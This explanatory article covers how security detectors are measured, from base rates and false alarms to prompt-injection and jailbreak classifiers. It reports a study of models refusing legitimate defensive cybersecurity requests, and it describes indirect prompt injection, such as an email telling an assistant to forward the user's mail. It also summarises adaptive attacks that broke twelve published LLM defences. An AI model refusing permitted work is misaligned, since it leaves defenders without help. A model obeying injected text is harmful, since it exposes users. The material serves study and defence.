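# Accuracy, error rates and assurance standards for machine-learning detectors in security

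## Detector errors and what a security claim must say

A machine-learning detector in security is a model that scores an input and flags it as a likely attack when the score passes a threshold. The input may be a file, an email, a login attempt, network traffic or a chatbot prompt. Vendors and researchers usually summarise a detector by its accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies correctly. A security team needs to know how often a determined attacker will get through, and how confident it can be in that figure. Engineers use the term "assurance" for confidence, justified by evidence, that a system meets a stated requirement.

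Malware detectors examine programs and documents for harmful code. Intrusion detectors watch network connections and system logs for signs of a break-in. Phishing detectors screen emails and web pages that impersonate a bank or an employer to steal passwords. Biometric detectors compare a face, fingerprint or voice with a stored sample to catch impostors. The newest detectors guard large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. These classifiers check the user's prompt, the model's answer or the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) for jailbreaks and prompt injections.

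*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the model's own user tries to get round the restrictions on its output, for example by persuading a chatbot to explain how to build a phishing site. A prompt injection exploits the way applications combine untrusted text with instructions from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer, in the model's input. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in a web page or email that the model will later read, and the victim is often the user. For example, an assistant summarising an inbox might read an email containing an instruction to forward the user's mail to a stranger.

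Sources use the term "prompt injection" differently. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from a nonprofit that catalogues common software weaknesses, applies it to any prompt that alters a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, including jailbreaks. The trade publication SC Media reports that OWASP's description has widened since 2023. The software developer Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. The distinction matters for measurement because a jailbreak detector must let through ordinary questions, while a detector of indirect injections must let through ordinary emails and web pages, many of which contain instructions meant for a human reader.

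### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

The model gives each input x a score s(x), which rises with the input's resemblance to an attack. The operator picks a threshold t, and the detector flags x when s(x) ≥ t. Biometric matchers usually score similarity to the genuine person instead, and flag low scores. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) evaluates the scoring and the decision separately. A detector may rank attacks above harmless prompts quite well but still block too many legitimate prompts to be deployable at the threshold its operator needs.

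Two error rates describe the decision:

- miss rate = P(s(x) < t, given that x is an attack)
- false-positive rate = P(s(x) ≥ t, given that x is harmless)

Raising t lets more attacks through but flags fewer harmless inputs. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of attacks caught, which is one minus the miss rate, against the false-positive rate as t rises from a value that flags everything to one that flags nothing. Random guessing gives a diagonal line, while a good detector's curve climbs steeply near the left edge because it catches most attacks at a low false-positive rate. The area under the curve, or AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, with ties counting as half.

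Available detectors differ widely in how they trade missed attacks against false positives. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested two publicly available prompt-injection detectors on the same prompts. ProtectAI's flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts and caught 8% of indirect injections. Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. The paper also tested a general-purpose LLM as a judge, using four differently worded sets of instructions. Depending on the wording, the LLM caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, and its false-positive rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.9%. The wording that caught 93% also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one test set, which would make it useless for guarding an email assistant.

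Operators often set a tolerable false-positive rate first and accept the resulting miss rate. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests jailbreak detectors this way, with false-positive limits of 1% and 5%. In one setting, it chooses the threshold using 200 harmless prompts from a curated collection. At the 1% limit, the threshold depends on roughly the two highest-scoring prompts. The paper then measures the false-positive rate on prompts not used to set the threshold, and repeats the procedure with prompts from real users.

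Reporting the AUROC avoids choosing a threshold, but it averages performance over all thresholds, including ones no operator would use. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) detects jailbreaks of diffusion language models, which fill in a passage over several passes instead of writing word by word. Its prompt classifier reaches an AUROC of 0.9998 for one of these models, Dream-7B. A detector with this AUROC could still miss every attack whenever its false-positive rate is below 0.02%. On a million harmless inputs, a rate of 0.02% produces 200 false alarms, and some operators cannot handle more.

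### A million inputs

Suppose a detector screens 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks. It misses 1% of the attacks and flags 1% of the harmless inputs. The confusion matrix, a table that sets the truth against the detector's decisions, looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless inputs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

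The detector correctly classifies 99 attacks and 989,901 harmless inputs, 990,000 in all, so its accuracy is 99%. A program that never flags anything would miss every attack but correctly classify all 999,900 harmless inputs, so its accuracy would be higher, at 99.99%.

The reason is visible in the formula. Write b for the base rate (the share of all inputs that are attacks), m for the miss rate and f for the false-positive rate:

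accuracy = b(1 − m) + (1 − b)(1 − f)

When b is one in ten thousand, the miss rate barely affects accuracy. If the miss rate rises from 1% to 50%, 49 more attacks succeed, but accuracy falls only from 99% to 98.995%, which still rounds to 99.0%. The false alarms are also a problem, because even at a 1% miss rate only 99 of the 10,098 flags point to a real attack.

A test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs removes this distortion. Accuracy is then the simple average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless inputs passed. But deployed detectors rarely receive traffic balanced this way, and accuracy still does not separate misses from false alarms.

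### Three meanings of "failure rate"

Dropping accuracy in favour of the miss rate helps, though "the detector misses 1% of attacks" can still mean three different things.

A detector's reported miss rate is usually an average over a test set. A researcher collects n known attacks, runs the detector on them and divides the number of misses by n. The result depends on which attacks are in the set. If one malware sample in 100 gets through, adding a second copy of that sample nearly doubles the miss rate, although the detector has not changed.

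The operator cares more about the miss rate on current attacks, P(s(x) < t) for x drawn from what attackers are sending this month. Suppose the detector missed the one test sample because its author had compressed it with an unusual tool. Once other criminals hear of the tool and start compressing all their files with it, the miss rate in use climbs towards 100%, while the test-set average remains 1%. The miss rate in use is also hard to observe, because a missed attack raises no alarm and the operator may learn of it months later or never.

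The worst case is the highest probability of a miss over all the inputs an attacker could send. For a detector that always gives the same input the same score, this probability is 1 if any attack within the attacker's reach gets through and 0 if none does. In the compression example, the worst case was already 1 before any criminal had heard of the tool. If the worst case is 0, the other two quantities are also 0, provided the set of inputs it covers includes everything attackers send. A test-set average of 0 does not guarantee that either of the others is 0.

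Research on language models often reports another number, the attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that this label also covers several quantities. The rate usually counts the attacker's goals rather than individual tries, and a goal, such as getting a guide to building a phishing site, may allow one try or hundreds. The paper re-examines a published comparison that reported rates of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for its rival. The first method had drawn 392 answers from the model for each goal and kept the most promising, while the rival had drawn a single answer from its final prompt. The gap between the two rates therefore cannot establish which method is better.

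### The parts of an assurance claim

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the international standard for the vocabulary of assurance, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Assurance therefore applies to a specific claim about a detector, not to the detector in general. The standard requires a claim to be a true-or-false statement that names a property, limits its value and the uncertainty about that value, and gives the period and conditions under which those limits hold. It does not cover how to measure the property. Applied to a detector, the requirements for a claim mean stating the type of failure, its rate, the confidence in that rate, the inputs covered and the attacker assumed.

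The failure needs to be defined carefully because the easiest event to count is seldom the one that does harm. A jailbreak prompt may get past the detector and still receive a refusal or an answer too vague to use. *Beyond AUROC* treats its detection rates as the share of attack prompts caught, not the share of harmful outputs prevented. Its manual audit of two widely used benchmarks had found that their labels did not reliably track actionable harm. Counting harmful outputs directly adds another source of error, because the judge (a person or a model) that decides whether an answer was harmful can be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues work through an example in which exactly half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems but makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured attack success rates are 60% and 46%.

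A security claim needs to state whether its rate is per prompt, per goal or per attacker. It should also state the confidence in that rate, because the same percentage is much less reliable from a small test than from a large one. The inputs covered should match the operational profile, meaning the distribution of inputs the system meets in use. The claim should also state the threshold and the period.

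Ordinary statements of accuracy leave out the attacker. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to state what their safeguards must prevent, which threat actors they have in mind and what they assume about those actors. One reason to do so, according to Vassilev and colleagues, is that current evaluations may underestimate the weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck than the testers could exploit. A result against a hobbyist working for an afternoon is no evidence of how a detector would perform against a funded team working for a month.

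*Beyond the Prompt* supplies a real "99% accurate" to rewrite. On the test split, the part of its data held back from training, the Dream-7B prompt classifier has an accuracy of 0.9902. A complete claim about a chatbot behind such a detector might run as follows, with every number chosen for illustration:

> For the next six months, an attacker who knows the published jailbreaks, sees only whether a prompt was blocked and has 100 tries per request will get a usable answer to at most 1% of the requests the product's policy forbids. The threshold flags at most 1% of harmless prompts from the product's own users. Confidence in both limits is 95%.

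The accuracy figure adds little support for the claim, because it counts wrong labels on prompts, whereas the claim concerns usable answers. It also combines misses and false alarms. The paper's accuracies and F1 scores (F1 combines precision with the share of attacks caught) are all consistent with an evaluation set of 410 prompts, about half of them attacks. That size is inferred from the rounding, but if it is right, an accuracy of 0.9902 means four errors. If all four were misses, the detector would miss about 2% of attacks and raise no false alarms. If all four were false alarms, it would miss no attacks but would wrongly flag nearly 20,000 of every million harmless inputs.

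Four errors in 410 would also leave a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 2.5% for the true error rate, and that range would apply only to prompts drawn from the same source as the test split. The accuracy figure does not measure performance against an attacker who reacts to being blocked and tries again, so it does not support the limit of 100 tries. It does not support the six months either. The AI Security Institute recommends that developers reassess their safeguards regularly, because new jailbreaks can undo a result that was sound on the day of release.

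## Why rare attacks make false alarms the first limit

In the million-input example, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs raised about a hundred false alarms for every attack it caught. A detector's precision, the share of its flags that point to a real attack, depends on how common attacks are as well as on the detector itself. When attacks are rare, precision can be close to zero even if both error rates are very low. Somebody has to deal with the flags, so the number of false alarms an organisation can handle determines how many attacks it catches.

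### Precision from Bayes' theorem

A test measures the probability of a flag given an attack. The person reading an alarm wants the probability of an attack given a flag, and Bayes' theorem converts one into the other. As before, b is the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false-positive rate. Attacks that the detector flags make up b(1 − m) of all inputs, and harmless inputs that it flags make up (1 − b)f. Precision is the share of attacks among everything flagged:

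precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

The ratio of real to false alarms is easier to reason with:

real alarms / false alarms = b/(1 − b) × (1 − m)/f

A detector that already catches half of all attacks can at most double this ratio by catching more, whereas cutting f to a tenth multiplies it by ten. At least half of the alarms are real only if f is at most b(1 − m)/(1 − b). When attacks are rare, this limit is roughly the base rate, or less if the detector misses some attacks.

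### Axelsson's calculation

Stefan Axelsson, then at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, applied this reasoning to computer break-ins. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small Unix installation with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. It writes 1,000,000 audit records (log entries of what users and programs did) each day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, admitting that real figures were hard to get, and took from his own earlier study of intrusion traces an estimate of ten records per intrusion. The base rate is then

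b = (2 × 10) / 1,000,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁵

or one record in 50,000. Axelsson grouped the records into events of ten, which gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. The table applies the precision formula to his installation.

| False-positive rate per event | False alarms a day | Precision if it catches every intrusion | Precision if it catches 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.14% |
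| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 16.7% | 12.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 95.2% | 93.3% |

Axelsson concluded that a useful detector needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000. He based this limit on how people respond to false alarms. His example installation has one security officer, who probably has other duties. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the officer might still find time for all 100 false alarms, but only two alarms in 102 would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care by then. He knew of no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most people have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. This is the weakest part of the argument, and he asked for more research on it.

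The result also depends on the unit of counting. If each intrusion left one record instead of ten and the detector judged each record separately, the base rate would be two in a million, and precision at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would fall from 67% to 17%. A false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per record, event, file, prompt or some other unit.

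Axelsson also calculated the probability that there is no attack when no alarm sounds, and found no cause for concern because it is close to 1 for any plausible detector. But this measure has the same flaw as accuracy, because a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.998%.

In 1999 Axelsson doubted that even detectors working from fixed rules could reach a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 while catching 50% to 70% of intrusions. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared that target with published test results. The anomaly detectors, which flag departures from normal behaviour, all had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. A few other systems came close, including the best performer in an evaluation funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Axelsson was wary of that result because he suspected that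 the evaluators had varied the attacks between training and testing but left the harmless traffic much the same, which would make the false-positive rate look too low.

### How false alarms set the miss rate

If a team can check A false alarms a day and its detector screens N harmless inputs a day, the false-positive rate can be at most A/N. That limit determines the lowest threshold the team can use, and the threshold determines the miss rate. According to *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on automating attack investigations, analysts need 10 to 20 minutes for each high-severity alert, so one person can handle 24 to 48 in an eight-hour day. If the detector screens a million harmless events a day, one person can check every false alarm only if the false-positive rate is at most about 1 in 40,000 at 20 minutes per alert, or 1 in 20,000 at 10 minutes.

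A hypothetical detector illustrates how limiting false alarms affects the miss rate. Its scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 for harmless inputs and 3 for attacks. Its AUROC is 0.983, and at the best threshold it classifies 93% of a balanced test set correctly.

| False-positive rate | Threshold | Attacks caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 75% |
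| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 46% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 24% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.26 | 10% |

The detector and its AUROC are the same in every row, but an operator with Axelsson's requirement would miss nine attacks in ten. Performance at false-positive rates below 1% barely affects the AUROC, because that part of the ROC curve can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. A useful report therefore gives the share of attacks caught at a stated false-positive rate, chosen based on the number of inputs and the number of alarms the team can check.

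The AUROC makes more sense for comparing methods across many workloads. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) ranked alerts by estimated risk so that analysts could start at the top and stop when they ran out of time. The best combination of ranking rules averaged an AUROC of 0.92 over eight datasets, against 0.72 for ranking by the severity level attached to each rule. But one dataset contains 15,060 alerts that a single tool raised in one company's network in a week. A team with time for 350 of them would see only the top 2.3% of the ranking, and the average AUROC does not measure how many attacks are in that 2.3%.

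Measuring a very low false-positive rate also takes a lot of harmless data. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a test on 100,000 harmless inputs produces one false alarm on average, which is far too few to measure the rate well. *Beyond AUROC* set its 1% threshold using 200 harmless prompts, which could not support a claim about a rate anywhere near 1 in 100,000.

Security teams can also cut false alarms by writing exceptions, but these too reduce detection. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of hand-written detection rules. One rule raises an alert when somebody deletes or disables important scheduled tasks in Windows. Upgrades of Microsoft's antivirus program kept setting it off, so a maintainer excluded all machine accounts. Across the collection, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times,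 and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later. Just by choosing a suitable file name, an attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of the exclusions that refer to a file path. The study examined the text of the rules and did not count missed attacks, so it shows gaps an attacker could use but not how often anyone has used them.

### Alarm loads in security operations centres

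A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that monitors an organisation's systems and investigates alerts. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed count of these alerts, from the nine-person SOC of a US supercomputing centre. One network-monitoring tool raised 115.6 million alerts between April 2018 and July 2022. It averaged about 134,000 a day until August 2020 and about 24,000 a day from December 2020. An automatic system also began blocking some of the traffic that December, which still left analysts with about 13,764 alerts a day.

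For the later period Yang and colleagues sorted the alerts by cause:

| Cause | Share of 14.4 million alerts |
| --- | --- |
| Legitimate activity that matched a rule ("benign trigger") | 48.91% |
| Failed attack | 27.37% |
| Unknown | 23.72% |
| Successful attack | 0.01% |

The last row's ratio of one in ten thousand counts only successful attacks, while Axelsson counted attempts, so it can't be compared directly with his precision. If failed attacks count too, at least 27% of the alerts were real. The unit of counting matters here as well, because 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts for successful attacks came from a single compromised database server. Another attack, in which an insider used the centre's computers to mine cryptocurrency, set off one alert on a day with 24,921. Despite their number, the network alerts missed four of the 11 successful attacks in the full period.

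Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues (2025), in *Ruling the Unruly*, examined two customers of a commercial SOC and found about 30 million alerts and 42 incidents over 390 days, or roughly 700,000 alerts per incident. Analysts had to read fewer alerts than that, because the count includes alerts from rules the SOC had already suppressed as too noisy. The study also found that rules matching a general feature of malicious behaviour, which designers write to catch more variants of an attack, created significantly more unnecessary work.

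*From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of LLM use in security, gives much lower figures, with a median of roughly 100 alerts a day per organisation and nearly 1,000 in the largest environments, although it also cites reports of well over ten thousand. No standard benchmark exists, and much of the spread probably comes from whether alerts are counted before or after filtering. Raw totals can also exaggerate the human effort. More than 2.5 million of the benign triggers at the supercomputing centre were messages about failed logging, and a single filter can remove most of a group like that.

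The often-repeated figure of 99% false alarms rests on one interviewee's estimate for his own team. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), the source of the figure, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 people at seven SOCs. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and two disagreed. One respondent found a real threat in one of every 100 alerts investigated, and another found real threats in 50 of every 200.

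An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues concluded instead that SOC staff do not regard false positives as a major problem. Alahmadi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different meanings of "false positive". Most of the alarms their interviewees complained about were benign triggers, where the tool had correctly recognised a pattern that had an innocent cause. One customer sold a product called a "drop table", and every sale set off an alarm for SQL injection, an attack that smuggles database commands such as "drop table" into a website. The analysts could not switch the rule off, because a real attack would match the same pattern. The distinction changes little for Axelsson's argument, since a benign trigger takes as long to check as any other false alarm. But it suggests that a better classifier will not remove many of these alarms unless it also has information about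 what the organisation sells and which tests it has scheduled.

Alahmadi and colleagues open with the best-known case of an ignored alarm, the 2013 attack on the US retailer Target. Attackers planted malware in Target's network to steal customers' card data. A newly installed detector caught the malware, and Target's security operations center in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis. Nobody there acted on it, so the attackers succeeded even though the detector had not missed the attack.

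### Refusals of legitimate users

When a language-model safeguard raises a false alarm, it refuses a user's legitimate request, and often nobody reviews the refusal. Cybersecurity is a hard case because defenders use the same words as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Scale AI, analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were for defensive work, so every refusal was a false alarm.

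The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (changing settings to make a computer harder to attack) and 34.3% of those about malware analysis, but none about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. Students who mentioned that they were on the defending team or had authorisation were refused more often than those who did not (21.8% against 11.6%).

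The base rate affects refusals too. If one request in 100 in such a group came from an attacker and the models refused all of those, defenders would still receive about 92% of all refusals.

The study measures refusals by the models themselves, not by a separate detector. Of the three 2024 models it covers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. These refusals result from the model's training, so an operator has no single threshold to adjust, unlike with separate classifiers such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The study also contains no malicious requests, so it cannot show how much protection the refusals provided. Its rates may not hold for current models.

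The 12.2% is probably too high as a count of refusals. Software assigned the labels by searching for phrases such as "I can't help", and in a check of 200 responses it marked 50% as refusals, while human annotators marked 35%. The overall rate can't simply be scaled down by the same proportion, because refusals were far more common in those 200 responses than in the full data. The paper's definition of refusal also includes unhelpfully vague answers, although Campbell (2026), in the Scale Labs post *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes the 12.2% as "outright refusal" and says that vague answers would raise it.

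### Where a false alarm is cheap

Axelsson's limit comes from a shortage of people to check alarms, because staff and attention run out long before an individual check stops being worthwhile. If checking an alarm takes c hours and catching an attack saves L hours, the check is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds c/L, so low precision can be acceptable. With a 15-minute check and an intrusion that would cause 1,000 hours of work, the break-even point is 0.025%, well below the worst precision in Axelsson's table. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100, his installation would spend 250 hours a day on false alarms to catch two intrusions. By this calculation that is worthwhile, but it would take about 31 full-time analysts to protect a couple of dozen users.

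A higher false-alarm rate is acceptable when no person has to read the alarms. A login detector that asks for a one-time code whenever it flags an attempt can wrongly flag 1 in 100 legitimate logins, since someone who logs in once a day would need the code only about every three months. If the same detector locked the account, the helpdesk would soon demand a higher threshold. The supercomputing centre's blocking system handled 44.9% of alerts without human involvement, and by Yang and colleagues' figures about two in five of those alerts were benign triggers. The centre could accept this because temporarily blocking an outside address usually does little damage. Alahmadi and colleagues note that most SOCs avoid automatic responses that might interrupt business, and Target's staff had switched off the function that would have deleted the malware.

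A second check makes a high false-positive rate easier to tolerate, but it has its own errors. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 SOC employees correctly judged 83% of the alarms they were shown from their own workplace. Suppose analysts misjudge 17% of both real and false alarms, which the study does not establish. Of Axelsson's 100 false and two real alarms a day, they would pass on 17 false ones and, on average, 1.7 real ones. Precision would rise from 2% to 9%, but analysts would dismiss about a sixth of the detected attacks. Software can do this work more cheaply. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for triage by a group of LLM agents, describes an earlier system that imitates analysts' decisions and closes harmless alerts automatically. Any attack it closes by mistake adds to the overall miss rate.

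A chatbot user whose request is refused can rephrase it and try again in seconds. When Campbell and colleagues removed claims of authorisation from requests that contained them, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. An automated agent responding to a break-in may have no way to rephrase, and Campbell and colleagues warn that it could leave a system exposed while reporting the task complete. Attackers can also reword refused requests, so a safeguard that makes retries easy for honest users gives attackers more attempts too.

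## Why average accuracy does not predict results against attackers

A detector can raise few false alarms, catch 99% of the attacks in its test set and still protect its users badly. The test data may differ from the inputs the detector receives in use. Attackers also choose what they send, and many keep trying until something gets through. The few attacks that the detector misses may cause most of the harm.

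### Test data that differ from use

Researchers usually split a collection of labelled examples at random, train the detector on one part and test it on the rest. The test score predicts performance in use only if the collection resembles the inputs the detector will receive, in both kind and frequency, and the detector has learned nothing about the test examples beforehand.

A detector has often learned something about the test data during development, a problem known as leakage. Duplicates are the simplest cause. Malware authors release families of nearly identical programs, so a random split puts members of the same family in both the training and test sets. Suppose half the attacks in a test set are near-copies of training examples, and the detector catches all of these but only 70% of the others. Its detection rate on the test would be 85%, but only 70% on new malware. Leakage also occurs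 when researchers tune the threshold on the test examples, or when some of the training data are newer than the test data, since a detector in use cannot learn from future malware.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten pitfalls of this kind. Unrepresentative data affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and leakage affected 73%. Every paper had at least three pitfalls, and only 22% of the instances were discussed in the text. The 30 papers were not a random sample, but 49 of their authors answered a survey, and all 49 accepted that at least one pitfall might apply to their own work.

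The same study measured how unrepresentative data can affect results. Arp and colleagues combined 10,000 harmless Android apps from the Google Play store with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores, then made a second dataset in which the malicious apps also came from Google Play. For DREBIN, a well-known research detector, accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0% on the second dataset, but the miss rate rose from 3.6% to 15.4%. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the address play.google.com, so the detector had partly learned to recognise the store instead of the malware.

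Artificial attacks can also be too easy to detect. In another experiment, Arp and colleagues used a recording of the Mirai malware spreading through a small network of cameras and similar devices. They compared Kitsune, a detector built from neural networks, with a rule that only counts packets in each ten-second window. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the counting rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%. The infection was so conspicuous that neither figure is a good predictor of performance against a less obvious attack.

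Time and base rates can distort a score even more. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) tested DREBIN and a second detector, MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. About 10% were malware, in line with estimates of 6% to 18.8% for all Android apps. They first used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data at random into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. Each part mixes all three years, so the detector trains on some malware newer than the malware it has to catch. They then repeated the test in the order of real use, training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from 2015 and 2016.

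| Test design (10% malware throughout) | F1 score, DREBIN | F1 score, MaMaDroid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten-fold cross-validation over all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The MaMaDroid paper reported F1 scores of up to 0.99 in a setting where 86% of the apps were malware. Pendlebury and colleagues tested the effect of such a high base rate by training MaMaDroid on data from 2014 with 90% malware. On later apps, its F1 score was 0.96 when 90% of them were malware and 0.30 when 10% were. The score of 0.96 is only slightly better than the 0.95 a program would get by flagging every app in a test set with 90% malware, since nine in ten of its flags would be correct and it would miss nothing.

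The extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) found that detectors may not perform consistently over time even when they are retrained on newer samples. Older mistakes have also persisted in research on language models. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of LLM security research, found data leakage in more than 20% of the papers it examined. The papers' authors had discussed only 15.71% of the pitfalls the review identified.

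### Prompt classifiers on datasets they have never seen

Max Fomin, of the security company Zenity, tested detectors of malicious prompts in a way that removes one form of leakage. *When Benchmarks Lie*, first posted in February 2026, combines 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include jailbreaks, indirect injections, openly harmful requests, and ordinary questions and emails. His detector is a simple classifier that reads an LLM's internal activations. He trained it on 17 of the datasets, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. For comparison, he ran ordinary five-fold cross-validation, in which prompts from every dataset appear in both training and testing.

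| Language model supplying the activations | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, whole dataset left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the chance of ranking a random attack below a random harmless prompt rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Some of this increase may come from pooling the scores of separately trained classifiers, whose scales can differ. But accuracy on individual datasets, which pooling does not affect, also fell. On one dataset, it fell from 94.5% for test prompts from a familiar source to 69.1% when the whole dataset was new. On another, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

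The gap probably arises because the classifier partly learns to recognise datasets. Most datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so any feature that identifies the source also reveals the label. For example, a prompt laid out like an email from the Enron archive is always harmless in this collection. A separate classifier that Fomin trained to name a prompt's source was right 96.6% of the time. He does not claim to have proved that these shortcuts cause the gap, because removing 14 of them changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points. He also tried seven standard methods for making classifiers generalise better, and none came close to closing the gap.

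The averages also hide how uneven detection is. The classifier caught 98.9% of one set of injections against AI agents when it read Llama's activations, but none when it read those of the smaller Qwen model. Existing products also had trouble with unfamiliar attacks. According to *When Benchmarks Lie*, Meta's PromptGuard 2, Meta's LlamaGuard and a general-purpose LLM used as a judge caught between 7% and 37% of indirect attacks. PromptGuard 2 wrongly flagged only 0.4% of harmless prompts, so it might have caught more attacks with a lower threshold.

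Leaving whole datasets out of training gives a better estimate of a detector's performance on unfamiliar data. Fomin warns that this does not measure robustness against an attacker, because a left-out dataset is still a fixed collection that somebody wrote before seeing the detector.

### From an average to a maximum

Take one attacker's goal g, such as running a particular piece of ransomware. Let R(g) be the set of all inputs that achieve g and that the attacker is able to produce, for instance the same program compressed, reordered or rewritten. Let miss(x) be 1 if the detector fails to flag x and 0 if it flags it. A test set estimates

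average miss rate = Σ P(x) × miss(x)

where the sum runs over all attacks and P(x) is the probability of attack x in the test data. An attacker who can search R(g) will send whichever input gets through, so for that attacker the relevant quantity is

worst case for goal g = max of miss(x) over all x in R(g)

P(x) no longer appears in the formula, so a single input that gets through makes the worst case 1, however rare that input was in the test data. The average of the worst case over all goals is the share of goals that a perfect searcher could achieve.

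A detector can have a tiny average miss rate even when an attacker can achieve 100% of their goals. Imagine 10,000 goals, each achievable with 10,000 different inputs, all equally common in the test data. Detector A misses exactly one input for each goal. Detector B misses all 10,000 inputs for a single goal and no others. Both miss 10,000 of the 100 million inputs, an average miss rate of 0.01%. An attacker who can find every missed input achieves every goal against detector A but only one against detector B. The average miss rate is the same for both because it depends on how many inputs are missed, not on how they are spread across goals.

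The attacker still has to find the one input that detector A misses, which takes about 5,000 tries on average if he learns only whether each input was blocked. More detailed feedback can make the search much shorter. Suppose an attack involves 20 choices with two options each, which gives 1,048,576 versions, and only one version gets through. If the attacker can see the detector's score and each choice raises or lowers it independently, he can start with any version, change one choice at a time and keep the changes that lower the score. This takes 21 queries. Real detectors are seldom this simple, but the example shows why a gap of one in a million can be easy to find.

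A real search covers only some of the inputs in R(g), so its success rate is a lower bound on the worst case. A search that finds nothing may have been a poor search. An upper bound requires a proof that covers every input in R(g).

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

The largest test of this argument on language models is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions. The researchers attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose attack programs with small computing budgets, whereas Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence.

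All four classes of attack repeat the same cycle: propose candidate texts, score the results, keep the most promising and use them to write better ones. Gradient-based attacks need full access to the model because they use its internals to calculate which changes to the text would help. Reinforcement-learning attacks train a second language model by rewarding it when its attempts work. Search attacks use a language model to produce variations on earlier attempts and keep a varied pool of the best. In human red-teaming, people try to break the system by hand.

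| Type of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
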